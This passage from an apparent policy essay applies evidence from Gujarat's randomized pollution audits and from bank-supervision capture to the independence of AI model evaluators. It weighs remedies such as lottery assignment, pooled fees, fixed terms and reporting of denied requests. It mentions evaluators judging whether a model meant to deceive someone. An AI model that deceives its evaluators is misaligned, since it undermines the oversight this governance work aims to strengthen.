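The researchers also measured pollution independently at factories under the old system and found the audits nearly worthless. Auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust from chimneys. The independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. An auditor could write down such a reading without measuring anything and expect no trouble from the factory or the regulator.

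Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied with the law. Auditors who worked under both systems during the same period reported more truthfully at the factories assigned to them than at those that had hired them, so a difference in the auditors' skill or character cannot explain the result.

#### Pollution

Factories under the new system also polluted less. A combined measure of their air and water pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme cases.

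The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Back-checks alone might have achieved much of the gain, or they might have done little if factories had still chosen their auditors. Gujarat's regulator found the results convincing enough to adopt random assignment for its audits in 2015.

### What carries over to secret work

Random assignment and central payment need very little change to work for reviews of secret material. An AI evaluator, like a factory's auditor, can lose a client by reporting bad news. Assigning and paying reviewers this way doesn't require anyone else to see confidential material, and the host can insist that every reviewer on the list meets its security standards before anyone draws a name.

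Assigning AI evaluators by lottery is difficult in practice because few are qualified. A lottery is not much use if only one organization can do the work, and it could assign a biology specialist to study a hacking test. The assigning body could keep a separate list for each subject and let the developer strike one name for a stated reason, such as a tie to a competitor.

Back-checks are much harder in secret work than in Gujarat, where a second team could put a probe into the same chimney a few weeks later. A second reviewer of secret work needs the same access as the first, so the host has to trust more people. The evidence may also have changed, because a company can retrain or delete a model between visits. And honest experts can disagree more easily about whether a model meant to deceive someone than about whether a dust reading is above the limit.

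The organizers of a review could still check parts of it:

- The company could keep a sealed copy of the model and records for a year, so that a second evaluator can repeat a few tests chosen at random.
- An official could hide known examples of misbehavior in the records and see whether the reviewer finds and reports them.
- A government institute could act as the second reader where it already has the model, the clearances and a legal duty to protect trade secrets.

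Planted examples are probably the most useful way to judge a reviewer, because the organizers know the right answer beforehand. But they would only show whether the reviewer catches the kinds of problems someone had already thought of.

Gujarat's factories also answered to a regulator that could punish them. A truthful report on an AI company may change very little if nobody who receives it can penalize the company. The pollution results therefore apply best to reviews for the European Commission, which can fine developers, and less well to voluntary reviews in the United States.

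### Capture without money

A reviewer can come to see things the host's way even without a bribe or job offer. Political scientists call this capture. In secret work, the reviewer learns the subject from the host's experts and asks those same people for documents, passwords and explanations. A reviewer with a reputation for being difficult could get this help more slowly, even if the host never formally refuses a request.

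Anthropic compared its own arrangement to bank supervision, but bank supervisors have not always stayed independent of the banks. After the financial crisis of 2008, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to study why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report found that they deferred to the banks and were reluctant to speak up, partly because they relied on the banks for information. One person told him that capture had set in within three weeks on the job. These supervisors had legal powers and public salaries, which embedded AI evaluators generally lack.

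METR has acknowledged withholding some weak but unflattering claims, partly to protect its working relationships. A reader's comment under METR's summary of its Frontier Risk Report described the problem well: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

Clearances can have a similar effect on government reviewers. An adviser who loses a clearance cannot do the work and, under *Egan*, has little chance of overturning the decision. Members of Congress have no clearance to lose, but they depend on agencies to be candid about programs they cannot see for themselves. A committee chair who regularly hears secrets might naturally worry that a public quarrel would end the informal conversations that the law doesn't require.

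Job offers can also affect reviewers' independence. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, describes outside experts on AI moving to the companies they used to critique. He puts median salaries for American professors of philosophy, political science and economics between $80,000 and $124,000, and reports that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. He thinks access may tempt them even more than pay. Evaluators compete with AI companies for the same people. Barnes has written that the pay AI companies offer makes it harder for METR to recruit, which makes METR more dependent on its donors.

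Readers can look for capture in a reviewer's record over several years. It is a bad sign if the reviewer never reports a refused request, criticizes only problems the host has already fixed, or softens its drafts after each round of the host's comments. A reviewer can show any softening by keeping every draft and publishing a list of the changes it made after the host replied. METR did something close to this when it published reviews of Anthropic's reports both as received and as amended.

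Reviewers can also make the opposite error of treating every friendly relationship as capture. Anthropic's staff gave METR information that no contract would have specified in advance. A reviewer who treats all employees as suspects will probably hear less from the honest ones.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | The host uses payment to reward or punish the reviewer | Someone has to govern the pool, and voluntary contributors can stop paying |
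| Assigned reviewers | The host shops for a lenient reviewer | The reviewer still needs the host's cooperation once inside |
| Fixed terms | The host ends the work because of a finding | Posts can stay empty, and a president may ignore limits on removal |
| Cooling-off periods | Reviewers hope for a job or contract from the host | Few experts may accept work that closes off better-paid jobs |
| Duty to report denials | The host quietly withholds evidence | Somebody with power has to read the reports and act |

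Paying reviewers from a pooled fund would deal with the conflict at Accenture more directly than any disclosure would. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposed in 2025 that AI companies pay into a fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each of the largest AI companies would contribute about $10 million to $50 million, similar to what big American corporations pay their financial auditors. That was roughly 0.05 percent of what those AI companies spent on buildings and equipment, so cost is a poor reason to refuse. A levy set by law would be safer than voluntary contributions, because a company angry about a report could not withhold its share.

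Publicly funded reviewers also face pressure, as the removals of 2025 and the proposal to halve GAO's budget show. A fund would be better protected if several parties appointed its board, members served staggered terms, and the law fixed its income for several years ahead.

A government that licenses reviewers can easily assign them too. In June 2026 Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* praised a draft of the federal legislation for having the government license verifiers. Under that draft, as under the later FRONTIER Act, each developer would still hire the verifier it wanted. Licensing keeps out incompetent firms, but a developer can choose the most lenient licensed one. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that tells the under secretary to pick each developer's verifier by lot from the licensed firms with the right skills and enough capacity.

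Fixed terms matter for contracts as well as public offices. OpenAI's first embedded assessments last weeks or months, and at least one of the evaluators expects a fuller assessment afterward. An evaluator hoping for that second contract has a reason to soften the first report. A single engagement of two or three years, which the company could not end early or renew, would remove most of that incentive. It would also give the evaluator time to learn which of the company's answers are incomplete.

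Cooling-off periods should be short and specific because the field is small. American law makes an accounting firm wait a year before it can audit a company that has hired a member of the audit team into a senior finance job. A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from using an evaluator for a time after hiring one of its lead reviewers. The restriction would apply to the developer and the evaluator, so a young researcher would not have to give up a career to do one review.

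A duty to report denials is the easiest of the five to adopt. Transluce has already obtained a right to publish OpenAI's refusals, and other evaluators can ask for the same in their contracts. A company that has promised openness will find it awkward to refuse, and the evaluator can weigh a refusal when deciding whether to sign.
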